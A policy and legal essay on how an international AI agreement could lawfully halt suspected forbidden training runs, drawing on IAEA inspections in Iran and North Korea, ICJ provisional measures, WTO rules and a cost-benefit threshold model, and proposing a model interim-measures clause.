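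Inspectors still visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that they returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in principle to end it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

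Inspections did not resume, apart from visits to the Bushehr power station. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Grossi wrote in a report of 13 November that the agency could not verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or conclude that Iran had not diverted any of it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown.

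The agency doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant at Isfahan in 2025, and inspectors planned their first visit for 13 June, the day the bombing began. They have still not seen it, according to the Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency also could not establish whether Iran had suspended enrichment, as the revived resolutions require. Grossi has seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), but he has no inspectors there to check.

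On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

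Iran has an interest in hiding what remains of its programme, but it also has a real complaint, since military action followed the agency's findings in both 2025 and 2026. A host that expects an air strike to follow an inspection report will see inspectors as gathering intelligence for the attack. The draft AI agreement could create the same fear because it allows sabotage and strikes on "credible evidence". A host would have more reason to accept a halt if the other parties promised not to attack the site as long as inspectors could confirm that its chips were off.

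### What carries over to chips

Even after the nuclear halts failed, diplomats still had some time because the plants needed weeks or months to produce anything useful. Chips don't need that long. The table's figures for chips assume that the cluster still works and that the run starts from scratch.

| Programme | Warning before the seals came off | Time from then to a result |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's reactor | 9 days | About two months to restart, then a year to make 6 kg of plutonium |
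| North Korea's stored fuel rods | 10 days | About six months to reprocess them, by its own account |
| Iran's centrifuges in 2006 | About a week | Three months to reach 3.5 per cent |
| 10,000 H100s | None, unless the operator chooses to give it | Up to a day of testing, then 28 hours to 10²⁴ FLOP |

North Korea and the IAEA exchanged letters for nine days before anybody cut a seal. In nine days, 10,000 chips would do 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times the limit for a new model. If a halted run had already done 90 per cent of the permitted computation, the same chips would reach the limit less than three hours after the restart.

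For large clusters, seals and cameras are not enough by themselves, even though they let the IAEA detect North Korea's breach promptly. The parties would also need either a lock that the operator can't open alone, such as a licence that requires the inspectorate's signature, or a response that starts without a meeting. Snapback is a model for that response because sanctions relief ends unless the Council votes to continue it. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to new chip shipments, with a deadline of hours instead of 30 days.

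The stored fuel rods resemble a checkpoint, since both hold the work done before the halt. North Korea kept its rods under seal on its own territory and could process them as soon as it cut the seals. Diluting Iran's uranium was safer because Iran would have had to repeat part of the enrichment. A checkpoint can't be diluted, and deleting it would make the halt irreversible. The operator could instead encrypt it with a key split between itself and the inspectorate. Neither could resume the run alone, and the operator would get its model back if the check found no violation. This works only if no other copy exists.

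After a brief monitoring failure, chips are easier to account for than uranium. If the cameras at a site with 10,000 chips go dark for six hours, inspectors can calculate that the chips did at most about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, provided that the chips are still there and the assumed speed is right. The IAEA cannot put a comparable limit on what Iran has done with its uranium over 18 months. The chip calculation stops being useful after a day or so, which makes restoring the cameras urgent, but it gives an honest host a way to recover from a short fault.

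The scope of a halt is harder to define for chips than for nuclear activities. Iran and the Europeans needed a year to list the activities that counted as enrichment-related, and North Korea's freeze did not cover enrichment. A halt at one data centre similarly leaves the country's other clusters running. An agreement should list beforehand which chips, storage, network links and research jobs a halt covers, because a suspected government will bargain over every item once the halt begins.

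AI chips also lose their value much faster than a reactor does. North Korea's reactor stood idle for eight years and restarted in about two months. On the four-year life assumed earlier, the owner of 10,000 H100s would lose about $156 million in a two-year halt, or half the purchase price, as well as the customers it could not serve. A halt as long as the nuclear ones would amount to confiscation, so the check has to be finished within days or weeks.

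The nuclear cases offer no evidence that states would accept a halt that quickly. North Korea froze its programme more than two years after inspectors found the discrepancy in its plutonium. Iran suspended enrichment about 15 months after the discovery of Natanz. Both did so after negotiation, under pressure, and in exchange for something they wanted. The Security Council's one-month ultimatum was the only attempt to impose a halt quickly, and Iran ignored it. The parties to an AI agreement would have to consent to halts when they sign it, before either is under suspicion.

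## The legal right to act before a violation is proved

If the parties to an AI agreement have not consented to halts in advance, a state that acts on suspicion must rely on general international law. The legality of its action depends first on whether the action breaks a promise. A government may refuse to sell chips that it never promised to sell, whatever it suspects. If it stops a delivery that a treaty requires, it needs a legal justification, and the usual one applies only if the other country actually broke the rules.

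### Unfriendly acts that break no promise

Retorsion is the legal term for an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts statements of international law, gives embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic contacts as examples. Such acts are legal whatever the motive, so a government can take them on the basis of a rumour.

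A hold on chip sales counts as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, only if no trade treaty applies or the treaty's security exception covers it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports or imports, except to protect essential security, but they disagree about how far this exception reaches. When European and Commonwealth countries stopped imports from Argentina in 1982, after it seized the Falkland Islands, other members disputed that the exception covered the ban. China brought a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that its national security was not for the WTO to judge.

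Retorsion breaks no legal duty, so an accuser that uses it over a false alarm owes no compensation. The accuser also doesn't have to give reasons, look for evidence or stop, which leaves the accused with almost no protection. The H20 restriction, for example, ended in a revenue-sharing deal without any inspection.

Retorsion also gives the accuser little power inside another country. The accuser can withhold new chips, cloud accounts or software updates, but it can't order a foreign operator to cut the power. An AI agreement would also reduce what a state is free to withhold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between member countries would be presumed approved, and a member that blocked them on suspicion alone would have to explain why the presumption shouldn't apply.

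### Countermeasures need a real breach

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit to make another state stop a breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 53 of its Articles on State Responsibility. International courts treat much of this text as binding custom, although it is not a treaty.

1. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law, and only to make it comply. The injured state suspends some duty of its own, for the time being, and as far as possible in a way that lets it resume that duty later.
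2. Article 50 rules out the use of force and anything that violates fundamental human rights. Both states must also keep following any dispute procedure they have agreed on.
3. Article 51 requires the countermeasure to be in proportion to the injury.
4. Article 52 requires the injured state to call on the other to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate.
5. Article 53 ends the countermeasure as soon as the other state has complied.

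The duty to choose reversible measures has limits. *Countermeasures*, which prints the Commission's commentary beside later court rulings, explains that a state with several lawful and effective options should pick one that it can undo. If the only effective option has some lasting effects, the state may still use it. But a countermeasure that causes irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which the Articles don't allow.

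Proportionality has decided international disputes. In the 1970s France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its way from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded by barring Air France from Los Angeles, which cost the French carrier more than the American airline had lost. An arbitration tribunal accepted this response in 1978 because the dispute involved an important principle of American aviation policy as well as money. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, was stricter in 1997. Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river into its own canal. The Court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

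These cases suggest that idling one data centre in response to a large forbidden training run would probably be proportionate, because the rule against such runs protects something important, but that cutting off every cloud customer in the country probably would not be.

As an exception to the notice requirement, a state may take urgent countermeasures needed to preserve its rights without first announcing them and offering talks. It must still call on the other state to comply, though it can do so at almost the same time as it acts. The Commission's example is money in a bank, which the wrongdoer could withdraw as soon as it received a warning. A checkpoint that an operator can copy in minutes is a close parallel.

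Countermeasures must also stop once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. The court can then order provisional measures, so the injured state no longer needs to act on its own. If the other state refuses to cooperate with the court, the injured state regains the right to take countermeasures. A political body such as the Security Council doesn't count as a court, and the Executive Council in the draft AI agreement, which consists of governments, presumably wouldn't either. An accuser could therefore continue its countermeasures while the Executive Council deliberated.

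### What happens if the suspicion was wrong

All of this assumes that a breach has occurred. The Commission writes that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the facts. If the other state turns out to be innocent, the countermeasure is itself a breach, even if the accuser sincerely believed otherwise. The 1978 tribunal remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation", but the commentary rejects the reading that an unjustified belief would be enough. The exception for urgent cases relaxes the notice requirement, but there must still have been a breach.

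Suppose the government that noticed the tripled traffic at the hypothetical data centre stops sending 10,000 chips that it has a treaty duty to deliver. Ten days later, inspectors confirm that the traffic came from a network test. The accuser now has to resume deliveries and compensate for the loss, which a large country can easily afford. More seriously, the innocent country has become an injured state and may take countermeasures of its own.

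The accuser also has to be able to prove the breach to whoever judges the case. Mexico taxed certain soft drinks in a way that hurt American sweetener producers, and defended the tax as a countermeasure against alleged American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2008 an investment tribunal called a prior breach an "absolute precondition" for a countermeasure. Mexico's defence failed because the United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether the United States had broken the agreement.

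In the same ruling, the tribunal held that foreign investors had rights of their own under that agreement, and that Mexico could not suspend those rights in response to something their government had done. If a state shut down a foreign company's data centre on its territory, the company might therefore win compensation under an investment treaty even if its home government had been cheating.

An accuser can lower its risk by relying on a breach that is easier to prove. Establishing whether a cluster carried out forbidden training may take days, but nobody can seriously dispute that an operator unplugged a power meter or that a government missed the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint. If the agreement requires operators to keep meters connected and governments to meet the deadline, a breach of either duty supports a countermeasure even if no forbidden training took place. The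 countermeasure must still be proportionate, so a full shutdown over one broken camera would be hard to defend.

International law sometimes goes further and allows a breach to be based on risk. *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026) reports that, according to the ICJ, a state may breach its duty to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of one. An AI agreement could similarly require each party to dispel a serious suspicion within a fixed time. The accuser would then need to show only that the suspicion was serious and that the deadline had passed without an adequate answer.

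### Consent given in advance

The simplest protection for an accuser is a clause in which every party agrees beforehand that it can be temporarily restricted on suspicion of a violation. The NUS Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2019) lists consent first, as Article 20, among the circumstances that stop an act from being wrongful. The International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures are also only defaults, which states can replace by treaty. Under such a clause, a halt would break no duty even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong, because the suspected state had agreed to that risk.

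The consent covers only what the clause describes. An accuser that followed the procedure would be legally protected even after a false alarm. But if it kept the chips off for a month when the clause allowed ten days, it would need another justification for the extra time. Each limit in the clause protects the suspected state, and detailed limits would give it a good reason to sign.

Advance consent to force is much more doubtful. Under the Commission's Articles, consent can't excuse a violation of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. If a state relied on the draft agreement's article on sabotage and strikes and the alarm proved false, its defence would be weak even though the victim had signed the agreement. A clause on switching off chips for a few days doesn't raise this problem.

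States can also lose rights by agreeing to a procedure. WTO members must get authorisation before retaliating against a breach of trade rules. If an AI agreement allowed any response only after the Executive Council made a finding, a veto could leave a member without the right to take countermeasures. The agreement should therefore specify what a state may still do when the Council is deadlocked.

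### Provisional measures by the Security Council

Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose a halt on states that never agreed to one. Before it decides who is at fault, it may call on the parties to a crisis to comply with provisional measures that keep the situation from getting worse. The measures are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned", so a state that complies admits nothing and keeps all its legal arguments. The Council must take account of a failure to comply when it decides what to do next.

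If the alarm is false, acting under a Council decision works well for both sides. The suspected state has not been found guilty, and the other states are carrying out the decision, so they don't have to justify a countermeasure. But the Charter sets no time limit on the measures and does not provide for compensation.

The UN Security Council has used Article 40 of the UN Charter mainly to stop fighting. In July 1948 it ordered a ceasefire in Palestine within three days, and a truce began on the third day. In July 1987 it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, which Iran took a year to accept. Resolution 1696 applied the article to a technical programme, Iran's uranium enrichment.

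A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Some votes on peaceful settlement require a party to the dispute to abstain, but votes under Article 40 do not. The United States or China could therefore veto any measure against itself. The Council could act against another country if no permanent member vetoed the measure.

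The veto can also keep a measure in place. If the Council ordered a halt without an end date and the inspectors then cleared the suspected state, lifting the halt would require a new resolution, which the accuser could veto if it were a permanent member. A resolution that expires after a set number of days avoids this, because the accuser would have to win a vote to extend the halt.

### Provisional measures at the International Court of Justice

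A court can protect the accused better because somebody other than the accuser weighs the evidence. The ICJ can order provisional measures while a case is pending. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five conditions that the state requesting them has to meet:

- The Court appears at first sight to have jurisdiction over the case.
- The rights that the state wants to protect are plausible.
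- The requested measure has a link to those rights.
- Without the measure, the rights risk irreparable harm, which a final judgment could not repair.
- The matter is urgent, meaning that the risk is real and imminent.

A request to halt a suspected training run would fairly easily meet the last three conditions, which are a link to the right being protected, irreparable harm and urgency. Switching off the suspected cluster is directly linked to the right not to have a rival train forbidden models. No payment will remove copies of a finished model, and the run may finish within days. The host would lose mostly money and time, which are easier to repair, and that also favours a halt.

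The plausibility test is harder, and the judges have moved between two versions of it. Under the first, the claimed right needs only some legal basis. Under the second, which the judges have used in most recent cases, there must also be some evidence that the other state is violating that right. The first version would be almost useless in an AI agreement, because every party would have a right against forbidden training, so any accusation would pass. Under the second, the accuser would have to produce something like the traffic and power readings from the hypothetical data centre.

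The Court sometimes refuses requests. In September 2025 it voted 13 to 2 to reject Equatorial Guinea's request that France return confiscated property (NUS Centre for International Law, *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin*, 2025). Verfassungsblog (2025) describes cases in which the judges skipped the first three conditions and refused because there was no urgent risk of irreparable harm. An AI tribunal could do the same and dismiss weak requests within hours, for instance when the suspected cluster has only 100 chips and would need months to cross a limit.

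### How long the Court takes

Requests have priority over the Court's other work, but the time from request to order varies widely. The last column of the table gives the largest cluster that an equally fast order could have stopped before the cluster's run passed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for a new model, assuming that the run began on the day of the request and the operator obeyed at once.

| Case | Request | Order | Days | Largest cluster stopped in time (H100s) |
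|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany v United States (LaGrand) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | 11,600 |
| India v Pakistan (Jadhav) | 8 May 2017 | 18 May 2017 | 10 | 1,160 |
| South Africa v Israel (Rafah) | 10 May 2024 | 24 May 2024 | 14 | 830 |
| Guyana v Venezuela | 6 March 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 56 | 210 |

The Rafah dates also appear in Husseini's *Last Chance for Petro on Palestine*, an advocacy newsletter that cites them to show how fast the Court can be. Fourteen days is quick for an international court, but 10,000 chips would do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, twelve times the limit.

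LaGrand is the fastest case, and an exceptional one. Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national whom the American authorities had not told of his right to consular help. Germany filed its request with the International Court of Justice the evening before the execution. The court made its order the next day without a hearing, and Arizona executed him later that day.

The president of the International Court of Justice can act faster than the full Court. In the Jadhav case, Pakistan had sentenced an Indian national, Kulbhushan Jadhav, to death, and India asked the Court to intervene. The next day, the president used a power in the Court's rules to ask Pakistan to act so that any later order could still have its effect. The request was not binding, but Pakistan did not execute him. An AI agreement could give one official a binding version of this power, to cover the hours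 or days before a full panel meets.

The Court could do none of this without jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction, so an AI agreement would need a clause sending disputes to the Court or to a tribunal created by the agreement.

### Binding orders and the record of compliance

Until 2001, lawyers disagreed about whether provisional measures ordered by the International Court of Justice were binding. In its final judgment in the LaGrand case that year, the Court held that they were and that the United States had breached its order. States have requested such measures more often since then. Saengkrai and Yüksel count requests in 13 of the first 62 cases, up to about 1990, and in 60 of 164 by March 2024. The United Nations counts five orders by the Court in 2024 on requests to indicate or change such measures. The judges have also become more cautious,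 granting fewer requests in full and more in part since 2001.

An interim order from the International Court of Justice binds a state even if the accusation behind it fails. In 2017 the Court ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia had banned. In its 2024 judgment the Court found that Ukraine had not proved the ban to be racial discrimination, but it still held Russia responsible for keeping the ban in place, because obeying the order was a separate duty. Under the same rule, an operator that restarted its chips during a halt would be in violation even if it had never trained anything forbidden. The rule is strict, but without it each suspect could decide for itself whether the halt applied.

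The International Court of Justice can also help a falsely accused state. Russia claimed that it invaded Ukraine in 2022 to stop a genocide there. Ukraine asked the Court to rule that there was none, and 18 days later the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, noting that it had seen no evidence for the accusation. A country facing sabotage over a training run that does not exist could use a similar procedure if the agreement gave it access to a court.

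Russia kept fighting despite the order of the International Court of Justice, and compliance in general is "patchy at best", according to *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). After the Rafah order, an Israeli government spokesperson said that operations would continue, according to India Today NE's *International Court of Justice orders Israel to halt assault on Gaza's Rafah*. Venezuela elected a governor for the territory it disputes with Guyana about three weeks after the Court told it not to hold elections there. Other states have complied slowly. In July 2011 the Court told Cambodia and Thailand to withdraw their troops from around the temple of Preah Vihear, and both did so a year later.

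These cases mostly involve war, territory or executions, where governments have the strongest reasons to resist. A ten-day halt at one data centre is a much smaller demand, so states may obey more often than the record suggests. But a government secretly racing for a decisive technology would have as much reason to resist as any government in these cases.

The penalty for disobeying an interim order of the International Court of Justice is light. Nicaragua broke one in a border dispute with Costa Rica and forced Costa Rica to seek a second. The Court declared the breach but did not make Nicaragua pay the costs of the extra proceedings, although four judges thought it should have.

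The Court has concentrated on monitoring instead. Since 2020 it has been able to appoint three judges to follow how the parties carry out an order. Since 2 February 2026 its rules have also required it to publish the parties' compliance reports unless a party objects and the judges agree to keep them private. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* warns that publicity may discourage some states from reporting and lead others to write theirs for the public. For a halt at a data centre, it would probably be better to give the reports to the inspectorate and the accuser, and publish only whether the halt is still in place.

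Some interim orders contain terms worth copying. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to preserve evidence of possible acts of genocide in Gaza and to report back within a month. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Court order* stresses that supporting the order did not mean accepting the charge of genocide.

But the Court has no deadline for its final decision. It made its first order against Myanmar, over the treatment of the Rohingya minority, in January 2020. Its decision that Myanmar had committed genocide came more than six years later, which is longer than any data centre could stay off. *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling* (Khin, 2026) calls on governments to enforce that decision.

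### The duty to look for evidence

The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health deals with this problem directly. Members normally have to base import restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets them act before the science is complete, subject to four requirements, which UNCTAD's *Dispute Settlement*, a training course, treats in turn:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
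2. The measure rests on the pertinent information available.
3. The state seeks the additional information that it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The last two requirements make the importing country responsible for ending the uncertainty, as a dispute over fruit shows. Japan banned imports of apples, cherries and other fruit that could carry the codling moth, a pest it didn't have. Exporters could gain an exemption by proving that their treatment killed the moth, but Japan required separate tests for each variety, so a successful test on one kind of apple did not count for another. The United States brought a complaint in 1997, and Japan argued, among other things, that Article 5.7 covered the testing requirement.

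In February 1999 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against Japan because it had not looked for evidence on whether the variety of fruit affected the treatment, and had not reviewed its requirement within a reasonable period. The duty to review had existed only since January 1995, but the judges held that a reasonable period depends on how hard the missing information is to get, and here it was relatively easy to collect. Japan later withdrew the requirement.

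If the parties to an AI agreement adopted that test, a reasonable period would be short. Inspectors can examine a declared data centre in two to four days if the operator cooperates, so an accuser that had not asked for an inspection within a week could not justify the delay.

Article 5.7 also has weaknesses. The ruling came almost two years after the complaint, and Japan kept its requirement in the meantime. WTO remedies generally do not compensate for past losses, so exporters could not recover theirs. Lang (2008) points out that it was not entirely clear what follows when a state fails to seek evidence or carry out the review. An interim-measures clause should state that the halt then ends automatically.

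A state can also keep claiming that the evidence is insufficient. The European Union has long banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. After losing a WTO case over the ban, it reclassified the part covering five of the hormones as provisional in 2003. A WTO panel found that the evidence on them was sufficient for a proper assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. In 2008, when the provisional ban was five years old, the WTO Appellate Body overturned that finding without deciding whether the ban was lawful. Intelligence agencies could prolong a halt in the same way, because they can nearly always say they need more information. A duty to search for evidence therefore needs a fixed deadline.

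### A model clause

The table drafts an interim-measures clause from these sources. The periods are suggestions for a declared data centre with inspectors nearby.

| Proposed wording | Taken from |
|---|---|
| The parties consent in advance to the measures below. A measure within these limits breaches no duty between them, even if the suspicion proves wrong. | Consent and special rules in the Articles on State Responsibility |
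| The head of the inspectorate may order a halt the same day if evidence makes a violation plausible and the run could cross a limit before the Council decides. | The ICJ's tests of plausibility, irreparable harm and urgency; its president's power to act before a hearing |
| The order lists the chips, storage and network connections that the suspicion concerns and affects nothing else. | The ICJ's link test; proportionality under Article 51 |
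| Of the measures that would work, the head of the inspectorate chooses one that can be undone. No measure may involve force. | Articles 49 and 50 |
| The accuser gives the host its grounds in writing when the halt begins, and offers talks that day. | Article 52, including its exception for urgent cases |
| The order is not a finding, and a state that obeys it admits nothing. | Article 40 of the UN Charter |
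| The host must obey the order even if it is innocent, and must preserve the evidence. Restarting early is a separate violation. | LaGrand, the 2024 judgment on Russia and the Gaza order |
| The accuser requests an inspection within 24 hours and hands over the evidence that inspectors need. If it does not, the halt ends. | Article 5.7, with the consequence that it leaves open |
| The halt ends when inspectors report no violation, and after ten days at the latest. Days on which the host keeps inspectors out don't count. If they find a violation, the halt lasts until they confirm that it has stopped. | Article 53; the review duty in Article 5.7 |

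A halt would end automatically and an innocent operator would be compensated, as under the customs rules on suspected counterfeits. Each government could also agree to settle claims by its own companies, so that a halt would not lead to years of arbitration under investment treaties.

The parties would have to exempt halts from the veto that the draft gives Council members over the inspectorate. The host would then need another way to contest a bad order. A standing panel of three judges with technical advisers, none of them from the accuser or the host, could hear the challenge within 48 hours while the chips stayed off. The panel could lift the halt by majority vote but could not extend it past the final date.

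The remaining loophole is withdrawal, because a state that leaves an AI agreement also ends its consent to a halt. North Korea threatened to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993. The clause should therefore keep any halt in force during the notice period for withdrawal. Finke would set that period at four months, long enough for the inspectors to finish their work.

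## Whether reversible measures escape the choice between speed and escalation

The model clause would make a halt lawful even if the suspicion proved wrong, but ordering one could still be a bad decision. Supporters of reversible measures claim that a halt that does little harm and that the accuser can undo needs much less evidence than an air strike, so a government can act on the first day without risking a war. A short calculation shows how much less evidence a halt needs, and how much the answer depends on the harm escalation would cause.

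### How much evidence a halt needs

Suppose an official puts the probability of a violation at a site at *p*. Let *L* be the harm if the violation succeeds, *s* the share of that harm that a halt prevents, and *C* the cost of the halt to an innocent site. *E* is the expected cost of escalation, meaning the chance that the other side retaliates multiplied by the damage that would follow. The halt is worth ordering if

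*p* · *s* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *C* + *E*.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which the official should act:

p* = (*C* + *E*) / (*sL* + *C*).

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the harm from a violation, *L*, is 100. A halt prevents 60 per cent of that harm, does 2 units of harm to an innocent site and adds 5 units of expected harm from escalation, which could be a one-in-twenty chance of a conflict as bad as the violation. The halt is better than doing nothing if the probability of a violation is above 7/62, or about 11 per cent. An air strike prevents 90 per cent of the harm, does 60 units of harm to an innocent site and adds 20 units from escalation, so its threshold is 80/150, or about 53 per cent. With these values, the strike is better than the halt only if the official is more than about 83 per cent sure of a violation.

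An alarm can be weak evidence when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 sites are violating the agreement, a detector that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites would flag 9 violators and about 50 innocent sites. A flagged site would then have about a 15 per cent chance of being guilty, which is enough to justify a halt but nowhere near enough to justify a strike. However, about 85 per cent of the halts would fall on innocent operators. If each halt idled 10,000 chips for ten days, the false alarms would cost roughly $240 million to $360 million in all.

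The margin between 15 per cent and 11 is thin, and small changes in the assumptions remove it.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | Does one alarm justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Yes |
| Escalation cost of 10 instead of 5 | 19% | No |
| Halt prevents 40% of the harm instead of 60% | 17% | No |
| Halt costs an innocent site 10 instead of 2 | 21% | No |
| Only 0.1% of sites are violators | 11% | No, since an alarm then means a probability of about 2% |

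The escalation term, *E*, matters most and is the hardest to estimate. It should count both the escalation a halt causes and the escalation it prevents. If the accuser would otherwise sabotage the site or resume its own race, a halt may lower the risk of conflict, and *E* could be negative.

Waiting for a second, independent alarm would raise the probability of guilt to about 77 per cent and cut false halts from about 50 to two or three, but it would also miss about one more violator in ten. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 11.6 days to reach the draft agreement's limit for a new model, so waiting a day still leaves most of that time to halt the run. With 10,000 chips the run is nearly over after a day, so the larger the cluster, the more innocent operators the parties must be willing to halt.

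### The same calculation in American courts

Judges face a similar choice when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant until the trial. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that a judge should minimise the probable irreparable loss of rights from a hasty decision, whichever side suffers it. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, expressed this as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Under his formula, a court should grant the injunction if the probability that the plaintiff is right, multiplied by the plaintiff's harm without the order, exceeds the probability that the plaintiff is wrong, multiplied by the defendant's harm with it.

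Leubsdorf's focus on irreparable loss is useful for judging halts. If a fund compensates an innocent operator for its idle chips, the operator's remaining loss, *C*, is only what money can't replace, mainly time.

Posner's version has no term for escalation, because a company that loses a motion doesn't go to war. If *E* is zero, the threshold for the illustrative halt falls from 11 per cent to 3. The risk of retaliation therefore accounts for most of the evidence a government needs, and compensating the operator does little to reduce that share.

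Posner's colleague Luther Swygert dissented, objecting to reducing a flexible judgment to a formula. Douglas Lichtman pointed out in 2003 that judges at this stage are unsure of every number they put in, and that the formula leaves out this uncertainty. Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz argued in 2005 for relying more on the plaintiff's willingness to cover the defendant's losses, since a plaintiff who doubts its own case will hesitate to make that promise. Between governments this works only in part, because a rich accuser can easily afford to pay.

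In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that environmental groups seeking to restrict the Navy's use of sonar to protect whales had to show that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. Without a minimum like this, a large enough *L* justifies action on almost no evidence, and this weakness is more serious for AI. An official who thinks a violation could lead to human extinction might set *L* at 10,000 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold for a halt to about 0.1 per cent and the threshold for an air strike to below 1 per cent. That value isn't far-fetched, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staff expect extinction. An agreement should therefore state a minimum level of evidence instead of leaving each government to work one out from its own fears.

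### Lost time and hidden chips

The harm that the ten lost days do to a falsely accused country depends on how much of its computing the halt covers. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power. If a country uses a million chips for research and a halt idles 10,000 of them, its research slows by about 0.5 per cent, and it loses a little over an hour of progress in ten days. With twenty such halts a year, it would lose about a day. The site's owner loses much more, as would a country with most of its research chips in one place.

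A pause also loses more progress as a race nears its end. Gan's scenario without a pause lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a day's pause near the end loses about five times as much progress as an earlier one. Raising *C* from 2 to 10 to reflect this puts the threshold at 21 per cent, and a single alarm no longer justifies a halt. But Gan places three-quarters of the danger in those last three months. If *L* doubles as well, the threshold falls to about 12 per cent.

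A mutual halt deals best with the problem of lost time. The accuser switches off as many of its own chips as it wants the suspect to switch off, so neither gains on the other. The accuser loses the use of its chips whether or not it is right, which raises the threshold for acting from 11 to about 15 per cent, just below the probability of a violation after one alarm. The parties would have to choose between halting equal numbers of chips and halting equal shares of their totals. Ten thousand chips are a smaller share of the American total than of the Chinese one, so Beijing would presumably want equal shares.

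Washington doesn't seem ready for this. After the September summit, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A leader who believes his country is a year or more ahead will see even an equal halt as a concession.

The rule also treats *s* as fixed, although an operator can lower it by moving the work. If a violator can continue elsewhere from a copied checkpoint, the halt may prevent a third of the harm instead of 60 per cent. After one alarm, when the probability of a violation is 15 per cent, a halt stops being worthwhile once *s* falls below about 44 per cent. If halts happen only at declared sites, they can also lower *s* over time, because an operator that expects them has a reason to leave some chips undeclared.

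*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) separates two versions of the problem. One is detecting a clandestine cluster, and the other is accounting for a run split among several firms or countries, where each part may look harmless. For the first, the agreement can give operators a reason to declare their sites. A halt at a declared site would be short and compensated, while a halt at an undeclared site would be uncompensated and last until inspectors had accounted for every chip. For the second, an alarm at one site should prompt inspectors to compare traffic at the operator's other sites during the same hours. Neither measure helps with a cluster that nobody has noticed.

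### When a halt looks like an attack

Some data centres serve armies and intelligence agencies as well as companies. If a rival demanded that one of them shut down during a crisis over Taiwan, the host's generals could reasonably ask whether the purpose was to blind them before an attack. If that fear raised the harm of escalation from 5 to 20, the threshold would rise to 35 per cent.

The inspection that follows adds to the fear. Daley explains that a monitor checking whether a run stayed below a limit may ask for chip counts, network traffic and details of the workload. From these it could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare because the openness that reassures one side also shows it where the other is weak.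 Daley adds that better analysis can make this worse, because software that finds a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from harmless data. Gan's model leaves this loss of security out of its monitoring costs, so it may make agreements look easier to keep than they are.

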